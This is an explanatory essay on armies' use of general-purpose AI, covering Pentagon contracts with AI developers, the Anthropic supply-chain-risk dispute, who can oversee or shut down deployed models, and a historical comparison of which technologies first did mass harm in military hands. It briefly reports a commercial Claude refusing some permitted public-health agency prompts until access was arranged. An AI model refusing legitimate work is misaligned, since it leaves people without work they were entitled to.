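# Military use of new AI, its large-scale harms, and whether private companies' part in it can be constrained

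## What is claimed about armies, AI and the companies that build it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft memos, sort intelligence, propose targets, break into computer networks and steer weapons. Until a few years ago, most of this software did one narrow job, such as recognising objects in images. Armies now also buy general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which companies build for many uses and sell to both civilians and armed forces. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War by the government since September 2025) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes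 from logistics to "warfighting". The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site sued to obtain.

Three claims recur in the argument over such deals. The harm claim is that powerful technologies, including AI, first cause mass harm through military use. The rivalry claim is that the major powers will develop military AI whatever anyone else does. The supplier claim is that companies should serve armies only on conditions, and that they can enforce at least some of them. People often treat the three as one claim, but they rest on different evidence, and a person can accept any one and reject the others.

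### Kinds of military AI

Much of what armies do with AI is office work. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial chatbots. The defence act that Congress passed the same month promotes AI for vehicle maintenance, financial auditing and logistics (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems. Anthropic also lists simulation and operational planning, which are closer to the fighting, among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

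A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, while a person formally makes the decision. The standard American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to combine intelligence and propose targets. NATO has also acquired it, and *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats the purchase as a sign that such systems are no longer experimental and are spreading through institutions.

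An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example would be a drone that flies to an area and picks out a vehicle to strike by itself. The Intercept notes that the New York Times described fully autonomous drones in use in August 2026. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Drawing on the Congressional Research Service, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, interpret this to mean that a commander need only assess the surroundings and decide to launch, after which the weapon may operate alone.

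Cyber tools find weaknesses in software and networks, for defence or attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites news reports that the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence arm, was deploying Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Surveillance tools collect and search information about people. The Israeli military stored and analysed millions of Palestinians' mobile phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* uses this example to raise the question of who protects people outside the United States.

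These kinds are harder to tell apart when one general-purpose model is used for several of them. The same model can summarise routine reports and the case for a strike. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* points to a lack of separation between commercial models and those in military use. A rule that permits "analysis" but forbids "targeting" therefore has to specify where one becomes the other in a chain of software and people, and examining the model itself may not reveal that point.

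### The harm claim and its parts

The strongest form of the harm claim is that a military system can kill many people whether it works or fails, because armies sometimes buy systems in order to injure. This can happen even without wicked generals. A civilian system usually has to malfunction or fall into the wrong hands before it does comparable harm. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the writer dynomight, collects the historical examples that make the idea compelling. They are the inventors of the machine gun, the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, several of whom hoped their work would prevent slaughter. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that debate about AI has focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, at the expense of the intelligence, surveillance and targeting systems that armies already run.

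"First" hides at least three separate assertions here, and they can come apart.

The claim that armies are the first to adopt a technology can mean that soldiers use it before civilians do. In that sense it is false of rockets, which German amateurs were flying before the army hired the best of them, even though V-2 missiles were falling on London and Antwerp by 1944. Civilians may also be the first to use advances in AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that stealth technology has a fundamentally military purpose, whereas AI is also used in shopping, farming and stock trading, so advances may start in commerce and spread to armies.

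Armies may instead be the first to use it at scale, meaning routinely and across a large organisation rather than in trials. Evidence for this would include the number of users, the volume of output and the share of decisions that pass through the system. Dynamite counts against the pattern because, although both sides used it in the Franco-Prussian War, dynomight notes that most of it went into construction and mining.

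Armies may be the first to cause large-scale harm with AI. Large-scale harm here means at least a hundred people killed or gravely harmed through the use of one system, and catastrophic harm means many thousands or more. The claim would be false if a civilian system crossed the hundred-person threshold earlier, or if the military deaths would have happened in the same way without the software. The second is harder to establish because, with a decision-support system, a person approves the strike and the software only contributes to it. The American strike in Minab, Iran, killed more than a hundred schoolchildren, enough to meet the threshold, but whether it counts depends on what AI contributed.

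The rocket shows that armies can adopt a technology late and still be the first to kill large numbers of people with it. Civilian chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would therefore be strong evidence against the claims about adoption and scale, but very weak evidence against the claim about harm. Mind Matters (2020) predicted that an AI catastrophe may come before global regulation, as happened with chemical weapons. This prediction resembles the harm claim but differs from it, because it could be true even if the catastrophe were a civilian accident.

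### The rivalry claim, and the argument the three make together

Palantir has made the rivalry claim most bluntly. In a 2026 summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, quoted by DW, the company wrote that "the question is not whether AI weapons will be built" but who will build them and for what purpose. It added that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". Fortune (2026) reads the passage as an answer to employees who resist military work, and Palantir is hardly neutral, since it sells the software in question. But the Pentagon acts on a similar view. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 includes the phrase "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. Literary Hub's *What the Rise of AI-Powered Weapons Reveals* reports that no military superpower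 supports a ban on weapons that kill without consulting a human.

The weak version of the claim, that every major power will have some military AI, is close to certain, because logistics software already counts. The strong version is that no power will give up any important kind of military AI under any terms. Evidence against it would be a major power accepting and keeping a binding limit, or a government dropping a programme after a rival showed restraint. If each country builds because it expects the others to, as the claim's defenders usually argue, then its choice depends on what they do, and a credible agreement could in principle change it. The word "regardless" would fit only governments that wanted these systems for their own sake.

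Opinions on what AI suppliers should do range from refusing all military work to serving the military without conditions. WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, told the United Nations that it opposes any military use of AI. Palantir, on principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. Anthropic and OpenAI take a position in between, setting red lines, which are uses that a supplier refuses to allow on any terms. Anthropic held to two of these, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which shuts the product out of military systems. A trial court struck down the designation in August 2026, but a second court upheld it a month later, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds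 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon holds that elected governments and the law, not vendors, set the limits on war. Some of its critics partly agree. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, lead author of *Mind the Gap*, calls it worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare that states are obliged to make.

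Joined together, the claims make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The first large-scale harm from AI will probably come from military use.
2. No major power will abstain from military AI.
3. So calls for abstention will not prevent the harm, and what remains open is how the powers build and use these systems.
4. A few companies make the best models, and armies cannot easily do without them.
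5. So the conduct of those companies is one of the few things left to influence.

This argument depends mostly on a premise that its proponents seldom state, that the military relies on a few companies. The premise looked sound in early 2026, when Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs Pentagon research, told Fortune (2026) of a "whoa moment" when the leadership realised how much it depended on one software provider. By September, Michael was telling reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other vendors, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. The figure comes from one official with an interest in the matter, but if it is even roughly right, a single supplier's refusal causes the Pentagon some months of trouble, at least while three rivals are willing to step in.

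The rivalry claim also weakens the argument for influence, because a state that will build military AI regardless will also look for other suppliers. Palantir uses the same premise to argue that American companies should build the weapons and ignore the protesters. The argument for influence therefore requires a further premise, either that several suppliers hold to the same conditions, that delay is worth having in itself, or that a supplier inside the system can do some good that one outside cannot. Whether armies are first matters much less, because the case for caring about military suppliers would be nearly as strong if a civilian system caused a hundred deaths before any military one did.

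### From the developer to the soldier

Whether a supplier has any influence depends on its place in the chain between the laboratory and the user. US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

The developer's training settles which requests a model tends to refuse. The developer also writes the usage policy, the rules on what customers may do. Anthropic made a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which left far fewer prohibitions than civilians face. Customers can also press for changes at this stage. One contract document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates".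 A government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but OpenAI and the Pentagon both describe the text as a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the language.

The cloud provider comes next and supplies the secure computers. Claude ran on Amazon's Top Secret Cloud. Before any new Claude model goes into service, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

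The integrator, in this case Palantir, is the contractor that builds another company's model into a military system. People at Palantir said that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a custom application (Albergotti 2026, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*). The surrounding software largely determines what information reaches the model and where its answers go. The integrator can also replace the model, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that the swap itself is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

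Once the model is on a classified network, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. Updating the model means replacing it with a newly trained one. Claude Gov keeps risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed and called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". In practice the company learns about operations second-hand. Fortune reports that after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's AI. Anthropic describes its contacts as routine. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had been used in the Minab strike.

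The operator comes last, and is an analyst or officer who sees answers on a screen and decides what to do with them. In March 2026 Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that Claude in this setting was closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Operators learn by trial and error which outputs they need to check. Kahn worries that when the model is replaced, they will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

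OpenAI says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines when the Pentagon uses its models. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs its own safety software, including filters it can update, and posts engineers with security clearance alongside the users. OpenAI does not install models on "edge devices", the computers aboard a drone or vehicle. However, the contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and outsiders have little to check OpenAI's account against, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section in the version that The Intercept obtained.

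The two arrangements give a supplier different leverage. A company that runs the safety software can, if its account is accurate, notice a forbidden use and block it. A company that hands over a finished model can do little more than withhold the next one. Michael said he feared that the software might go down, or a guardrail might trip, in the middle of an operation. According to the court's findings, Anthropic had no way to shut Claude down. But a model that has been handed over still keeps any refusals it learned in training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged access that suited the agency's work.

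## Did earlier powerful technologies first do mass harm in military hands?

The machine gun, the aeroplane and the atomic bomb are not enough to test the harm claim. They make it look like a regular pattern in history, but people remember them largely for their use in war. The table below adds chlorine, dynamite and biological agents, then five industrial products that became notorious for harming civilians. The threshold is still a hundred people killed or gravely harmed. For products that hurt people one at a time, such as cars, the table counts the victims together. Each date marks an early clear case, and smaller or unrecorded ones may have come before it.

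| Technology | First civilian use | First military use | First mass harm | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Bleaching cloth, 1780s | Ypres, 1915 | Ypres, 1915: about 1,000 dead | German army |
| Nuclear fission | Grid power, 1954 | Atomic bombs, 1945 | Hiroshima, 1945: tens of thousands dead | US Army Air Forces |
| Aviation (aeroplanes) | Wright brothers' flights, 1903 | Scouting and bombing in Libya, 1911 | Raid on Karlsruhe, 1916: about 120 dead | French air service |
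| Machine gun | Practically none | American Civil War, 1860s | By 1893, Shangani River, in today's Zimbabwe: hundreds dead | Troops of the British South Africa Company |
| Dynamite | Mining and construction, from 1867 | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | Bremerhaven, 1875: about 81 dead, over 200 injured | An insurance fraudster |
| Biological agents (laboratory-grown microbes) | Vaccines, 1880s | German sabotage, First World War | Lübeck, 1929–30: 72 infants dead, 173 ill | A vaccine laboratory |
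| Steam boilers | Pumping out mines, 1710s | Steam warships, 1810s | By 1838, the riverboat *Moselle*: over 100 dead | A private operator |
| Cars | 1880s | Army transport, around 1900 | Road deaths, early 1900s | Drivers |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | Aviation fuel, by the 1930s | Factory poisonings, 1920s: hundreds ill | Manufacturers |
| Asbestos | Insulation and textiles, 1870s | Warship insulation, by the early 1900s | Lung disease in factories, by 1930 | Manufacturers |
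| Thalidomide | 1957 | None | 1957–61: about 10,000 children with malformations | A drug company |

Armed forces did the first mass harm in four of the first six cases, and civilians did it in the other two. Civilians also did it in all of the last five cases, so the total is seven to four against the claim. That total deserves little weight, since the last five cases are in the table because their victims were civilians.

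### The six cases up close

Chlorine supports the claim best, because civilians had used it for 130 years before any army did. People also knew it was poisonous. *Reminiscences of the Effects of Chlorine, Largely Inhaled* (Coxe, 1848), a medical paper, noted that careless inhalation had killed people. On 22 April 1915 German troops released 150 tonnes of the gas north of Ypres, in Belgium, and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues) gives a toll of at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) estimates 800 to 1,400 dead and attributes a figure of 5,000 to Allied propaganda.

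The German army could do this only because German industry already made the gas. *Poison Gases in Trench Warfare*, a 1917 medical note, describes chlorine as a cheap by-product of other manufacturing. Eight months into the war, ordinary ammunition was short and the front had stopped moving, which *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* gives as the immediate reasons for trying gas. By 1918 the warring countries had used about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, which killed some 90,000 people and injured 1.3 million, according to *Trauma-toxicology*.

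Fission is weaker evidence than it looks that powerful technologies first do mass harm in military hands, because before civilian nuclear power governments owned practically the whole technology and nobody else could have done mass harm with it. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Ruttan (2006) traces fission from the German chemists who split the atom in 1938 to the office that the US Army set up in June 1942 to build a bomb. The first nuclear plant to supply a public grid opened at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1954. Even the early American civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, followed directly from the Navy's decision to develop a submarine reactor.

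Much the same is true of the machine gun, which had almost no civilian use. But the men who fired the Maxim guns at the Shangani worked for a chartered company, which complicates a claim about armies. The aeroplane is a somewhat fairer test, because civilians were flying before armies were. Early aeroplanes carried only one or two people, so a crash could hardly kill a hundred. Bombs dropped on a crowd could kill that many, and at Karlsruhe they fell on families at a circus.

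Dynamite counts against the claim in both its uses and its victims. In December 1875 a Canadian swindler, Alexander Keith, tried to sink the liner *Mosel* for the insurance money with a time bomb packed as cargo, but it exploded early on the dockside at Bremerhaven. If too few of the injured were gravely hurt for this to count as mass harm, the next candidate is also civilian. In 1893 the steamship *Cabo Machichaco* caught fire in the Spanish port of Santander with more than 51 tonnes of dynamite aboard. Perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 people gathered to watch, and nearly 600 people died. There may have been an earlier military case in the Franco-Prussian War, but armies of the time valued dynamite mainly for demolition.

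Soldiers had already used germs as a weapon when a vaccination campaign in the north German city of Lübeck did mass harm with them by accident. Between December 1929 and the following spring, 251 of the 412 infants born there swallowed a new live tuberculosis vaccine that the laboratory had accidentally contaminated with virulent tuberculosis bacteria. *Tuberculosis in Newborns* (Fox, Orlova and Schurr, 2016) reports that 72 of them died of the disease and that 173 fell ill or showed signs of it on X-rays but survived. More than a decade earlier, German agents had tried to infect the enemy's horses and other animals with anthrax and glanders, apparently without success, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

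### How the choice of cases decides the count

A few reasonable changes would alter these results substantially. If the first row covers all of industrial chemistry instead of chlorine, civilian use probably did the first mass harm there too, since white phosphorus was destroying the jaws of match-factory workers in the nineteenth century. The first six cases would then split three to three between military and civilian use. If the threshold rises to many thousands of deaths, biological agents move to the military side because of Japan's germ warfare in China in the 1930s and 1940s, and dynamite probably drops out. Excluding technologies that only one side ever used would remove the machine gun and thalidomide.

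Some cases are also hard to classify as civilian or military. Asbestos harmed factory workers first, but naval shipyards then exposed enormous numbers of workers to it during the Second World War. The shipyard workers who died were civilians, but counting their deaths only as civilian harm is misleading because the ships were for military use.

Scholars have the same trouble with selection. Ruttan examined six technologies (aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space systems) and found that American military money had driven all of them. *Review article*, a critique of Ruttan's book on the subject, objects that the book covers only the post-war United States and that its research is too casual for its conclusions. Ruttan admits that he wrote about several of the same technologies in an earlier book without paying particular attention to the military's role,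 though it was "sitting there in plain sight". Scholars can evidently overlook that role as well as overstate it. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) point to a systematic review of 60 cases of military innovation, drawn from 73 books and articles, that never mentions electricity. Studies of war and technology pick out weapons, so a reader who starts from those studies will naturally conclude that technologies become weapons.

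Ruttan's cases help show that who paid for a technology is a poor guide to who will first kill a hundred people with it. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first all-purpose electronic computer, whose first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. In 1960 the military and its contractors bought almost 80 percent of all semiconductors. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the network that became the internet. Computers, semiconductors and the internet all went into weapons, but in their early decades none of them did mass harm in the direct way that chlorine or the atomic bomb did. Chlorine had civilian origins, but an army used it to commit a massacre.

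A fairer sample would be technologies chosen for their importance, regardless of whom they hurt, such as economic historians' list of general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe note that almost every version of this list includes the steam engine, electricity and information technology. Steam did its first mass harm in civilian use. It is hard to name a first mass harm for electricity or computers, because they mostly act through other machines. Three cases are far too few to establish a general rule, but these three don't support the claim that powerful technologies first do mass harm in military hands.

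### Why armies might do the harm first

Intent explains more of the pattern than anything else. Civilian industry uses vast quantities of chlorine to disinfect water and to make plastics, paper and medicines. *Influence of Chlorinating Agents on the Formation of Stable Biomarkers in Hair* mentions fatal chlorine accidents, such as the 2005 train crash at Graniteville, South Carolina. The troops at Ypres knew the gas was dangerous, as companies do, but they waited for a wind that would carry it into people's lungs, while companies spend money to keep it out.

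Military intent does not guarantee success, as the German attempts with anthrax and glanders showed. The technology also has to be suited to killing. Around 1900, writers and inventors expected electricity to produce destructive rays. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace, but nobody managed to build one.

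War also shortens testing. The US Army went from setting up its bomb project to destroying two cities in a little over three years, and it had never test-fired the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. That bomb worked as designed, so haste brought the deaths forward but did not cause them through the kind of malfunction that arguments about testing usually assume. Civilians rush too. Thalidomide's maker sold it without proper trials in pregnant women. The tuberculosis vaccine was still experimental at the time of the Lübeck disaster, but its co-inventor, Albert Calmette, persuaded a court to treat it as routine medicine. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, this spared him from having to tell parents about the risks.

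Secrecy could let a dangerous military system stay in use after a civilian one would have come under investigation. According to Ruttan, for the first months of Corona, an early American spy-satellite programme, CIA head Allen Dulles allowed details to be shared only by word of mouth. Outsiders cannot learn from the failures of a programme that secret. In Lübeck, by contrast, officials opened an investigation within months, identified the strain of bacteria that had got into the vaccine, and followed the surviving children until 1933. But makers of asbestos and leaded petrol played down evidence of harm for decades, so armies differ more from hospitals than from companies in how openly they deal with harm.

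Armies also escape most ordinary liability. *BCG vaccination* reports that a court sent two medical professionals to prison after the Lübeck vaccine deaths. Germany issued official guidelines on human experiments in 1931. The gas attack at Ypres violated the Hague agreements on the conduct of war, but the other main powers then took up gas themselves. US law still bars damages claims against the government over wartime combat.

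This matters a great deal for whether harm continues, but less for who causes it first. When the *Cabo Machichaco* docked in the middle of Santander, Spanish law already limited a ship to 43 tonnes of dynamite, and the port's own rules forbade unloading it there. Rules and the threat of punishment may have prevented other first disasters. A list of disasters would not include those, which is one more reason to distrust the count.

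### What works against the claim

Militaries can be slow to adopt a technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz explains such delays with adoption capacity theory, which holds that an innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more it disrupts an organisation, especially when it threatens the organisation's leaders. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was committed to battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to observe where their shells landed. The American and Japanese navies had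 less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own.

Civilians, meanwhile, may use the technology in far greater numbers. When a product is dangerous in ordinary use, the number of people exposed to it can matter more than anyone's intentions. Cars would kill thousands of people a year even if no driver meant to. The armies that bought lorries and staff cars before 1914 could not have caused as many road deaths as the public. The number of users matters less when a technology is safe unless someone misuses it, which is why a century of civilian chlorine use has not caused a mass poisoning like the one at Ypres.

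Together, these mechanisms make early military harm more likely when a technology can kill many people directly and at once, an army can use it without reorganising, and it endangers relatively few civilians. Chlorine met all three conditions in 1915. Radio also endangered few civilians, but it could not kill anyone directly, and the US Navy had to reorganise to use it.

### Weapons and general-purpose technologies

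Ding and Dafoe make nearly the same distinction, although they write about military power rather than harm. They define a general-purpose technology by three features: it keeps improving, it spreads into a wide variety of uses, and it brings its full benefits only when other technologies and organisations change around it. They compare electricity with the submarine, which developed over the same years but had few uses beyond war. The US Navy acquired its first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in one morning and killed more than 1,400 men. Electricity took decades longer to spread through the armed forces, in searchlights, telephones, radio, gun control and factory motors.

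Whether any general-purpose technology first did mass harm in military hands depends on how the term is defined. Ruttan applies it to aircraft and nuclear power, both of which first did mass harm in war. Ding and Dafoe exclude both because their range of uses is too narrow. Ding and Dafoe's definition seems better for this purpose because it separates technologies that provide flight or heat from those used in every branch of an army and an economy. Under that definition, the pattern is limited to weapons and technologies that convert easily into weapons.

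Horowitz calls AI "the ultimate enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Image recognition, for example, can tag holiday photographs or pick out objects in drone video. The comparison with electricity also implies that armies will rely on civilian industry for AI. Before the First World War, the Russian army did all it could to promote electrification, but the country lacked electrical companies and engineers. At Tannenberg in 1914, its forces had so little signalling equipment and encryption skill that the Germans could read their marching orders, and about 100,000 Russians became prisoners. Russian submarines, which didn't need such a broad industrial base, came much closer to the British standard. If AI follows electricity in this respect, the history gives weak support to the claim about mass harm in military hands and somewhat stronger support to the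 idea that armies need their civilian suppliers.

The comparison has limits, some of which Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. Electricity is a single case, and some AI systems act autonomously, unlike dynamos. In 2021 they estimated that AI's gestation could last until around the 2050s if it followed electricity's timetable. That already looks slow now that soldiers have chatbots on classified networks. Their forecast also concerns the fighting power of whole armies, and a single application can do damage much sooner. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War of the 1850s, long before any navy ran on electricity.

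Single applications of AI can therefore fit the pattern even though AI in general does not. An autonomous weapon is more like a submarine than a power grid. Target-finding software is less obviously a weapon, but Horowitz's theory implies that armies will adopt it early. Writing about Project Maven, which began by analysing drone footage, he observed that such software was easier to introduce than most military AI because it threatened no high-status jobs and changed little about how the services worked. Drone swarms that might replace fighter pilots meet far more resistance. This implies, though Horowitz does not say so, that one of the easiest kinds of AI for an army to adopt is used only a few steps before the decision to kill.

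## Did armies or civilians adopt today's AI first?

Armies had weapons that could pick their own targets long before Project Maven. The earliest was the Mark 56, an air defence system that Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defences.

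The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, relies on very simple calculations. Its radar detects an object, and its computer works out whether the object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. If the speed is within preset limits, the gun can fire without a person's approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon, though an operator watches and can stop it. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that first flew in 1989, is also autonomous. It flies to an assigned area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto their source. Aegis, the larger system that links the radars and missiles of American warships, also has a fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship missiles.

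These weapons follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Image recognition and language models use machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from many examples. Armies had automatic anti-aircraft guns first, but that means little because civilians never needed them. Machine learning is a better test of who adopted AI first, because both civilians and armies had plenty of uses for it.

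### Image recognition

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven in April 2017. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he acknowledged that the department had so far taken only "tentative steps" with AI. Google Photos had already been sorting its users' pictures by their contents since 2015. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven, called commercial computer vision "stunning" in a speech that summer. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports that he also said the Pentagon could build what it needed only with commercial partners. Google was one of those partners, but it withdrew in 2018 after its staff protested.

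Maven's first job was to go through drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). Allen (2017), an admirer of the project, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what a single drone filmed. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Maven's staff labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software, focusing at first on 38 classes of object. Analysts tried early versions and told the developers what was wrong. In early December 2017, just over six months after the project received its funding, the first algorithms were helping analysts on real missions. The project had by then cost about $70 million.

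An important military use of machine learning may have come before Maven. SIPRI mentions an alleged American programme that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. Leaked slides about it date from 2012. But civilians had by then been using machine learning to filter spam for years, so even this programme would not put armies first.

Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Maven has since grown from a tool for counting objects in video into the Maven Smart System, which proposes targets. A contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In January 2026 the system had about 50,000 users. By September it had more than 100,000,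 and the official who gave that figure linked the growth to the war with Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, and called this "using AI at scale". Stanley runs the office in charge of Maven, and the total doesn't show how many of those targets the software proposed. Even so, American forces were using Maven throughout a large campaign, and no longer just testing it.

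### Language models

The public got ChatGPT in November 2022. More than two years later, when Donald Trump's second term began in January 2025, only about 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI, many of them through in-house models from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports this figure, which James Mazol, a senior research official, gave at a conference in September 2026. A smaller group already had Claude, through Palantir, when Trump's term began.

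The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with the four American developers show what it wanted more clearly than what it was using. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which doesn't show how much was spent, and the Pentagon did not specify the missions. Doug Matty, who then ran its AI office, said that "commercially available solutions" would speed up the use of AI in war, intelligence and administration (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). So nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, the military with the world's largest budget was paying civilian companies to adapt products the public already had. Chinese researchers may also be following civilian companies. C4ISRNET reported in July 2026 that some had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

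Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aims to turn the US military into an "AI-first" fighting force. According to Kraus, officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and a Barrier Removal Board is to deal with anything that slows AI down. Hegseth promised that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every network, classified or not. In September, Mazol still described the spread of the newest models to secret and top-secret networks as yet to come.

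Security explains part of this delay. Mazol explained that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it wants Congress to pay for data centres of its own. The department also tends to get products late. The military version of ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, on 31 August 2026, almost four years after the public version. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, says it can be used for work with controlled but unclassified information.

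Once staff had access, they took it up quickly. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July, less than seven months after it opened (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, Mazol put the number at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel and estimated that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. But the Pentagon's top AI officer spoke of more than two million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures can't both be right for the same date. Mazol's is almost the same as the July figure, so it may have been out of date.

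Outsiders have little to check these numbers against. By November 2026, the AI office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders. Its website listed only two of its leaders that month, and spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

More than a billion people now use AI, so even on the higher figure civilians outnumber military users by about 500 to one. The Pentagon has a higher share of users, since more than half of its personnel have tried GenAI.mil, while a billion users would be about one in eight of the world's population. However, this compares working adults with a population that includes infants, and it doesn't show who started first.

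### Did civilian AI do large-scale harm earlier?

Three cases from the 2010s suggest that civilians may have been the first to do large-scale harm with AI as well as the first to use it.

The case with by far the most deaths is the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, in which Facebook played a part. In August 2017, after militants attacked police posts, the army began killing Rohingya villagers and burning their homes. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar (2018) considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

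By then Facebook was using machine learning to decide which posts each user saw first, partly by predicting which ones the user would react to. This ranking could spread users' hate speech further. Amnesty International concluded in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's owner, Meta, had "substantially contributed" to what the Rohingya suffered. It relied on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on leaked company documents. In one document from 2016, Facebook's researchers wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, though they had been studying political groups in Germany.

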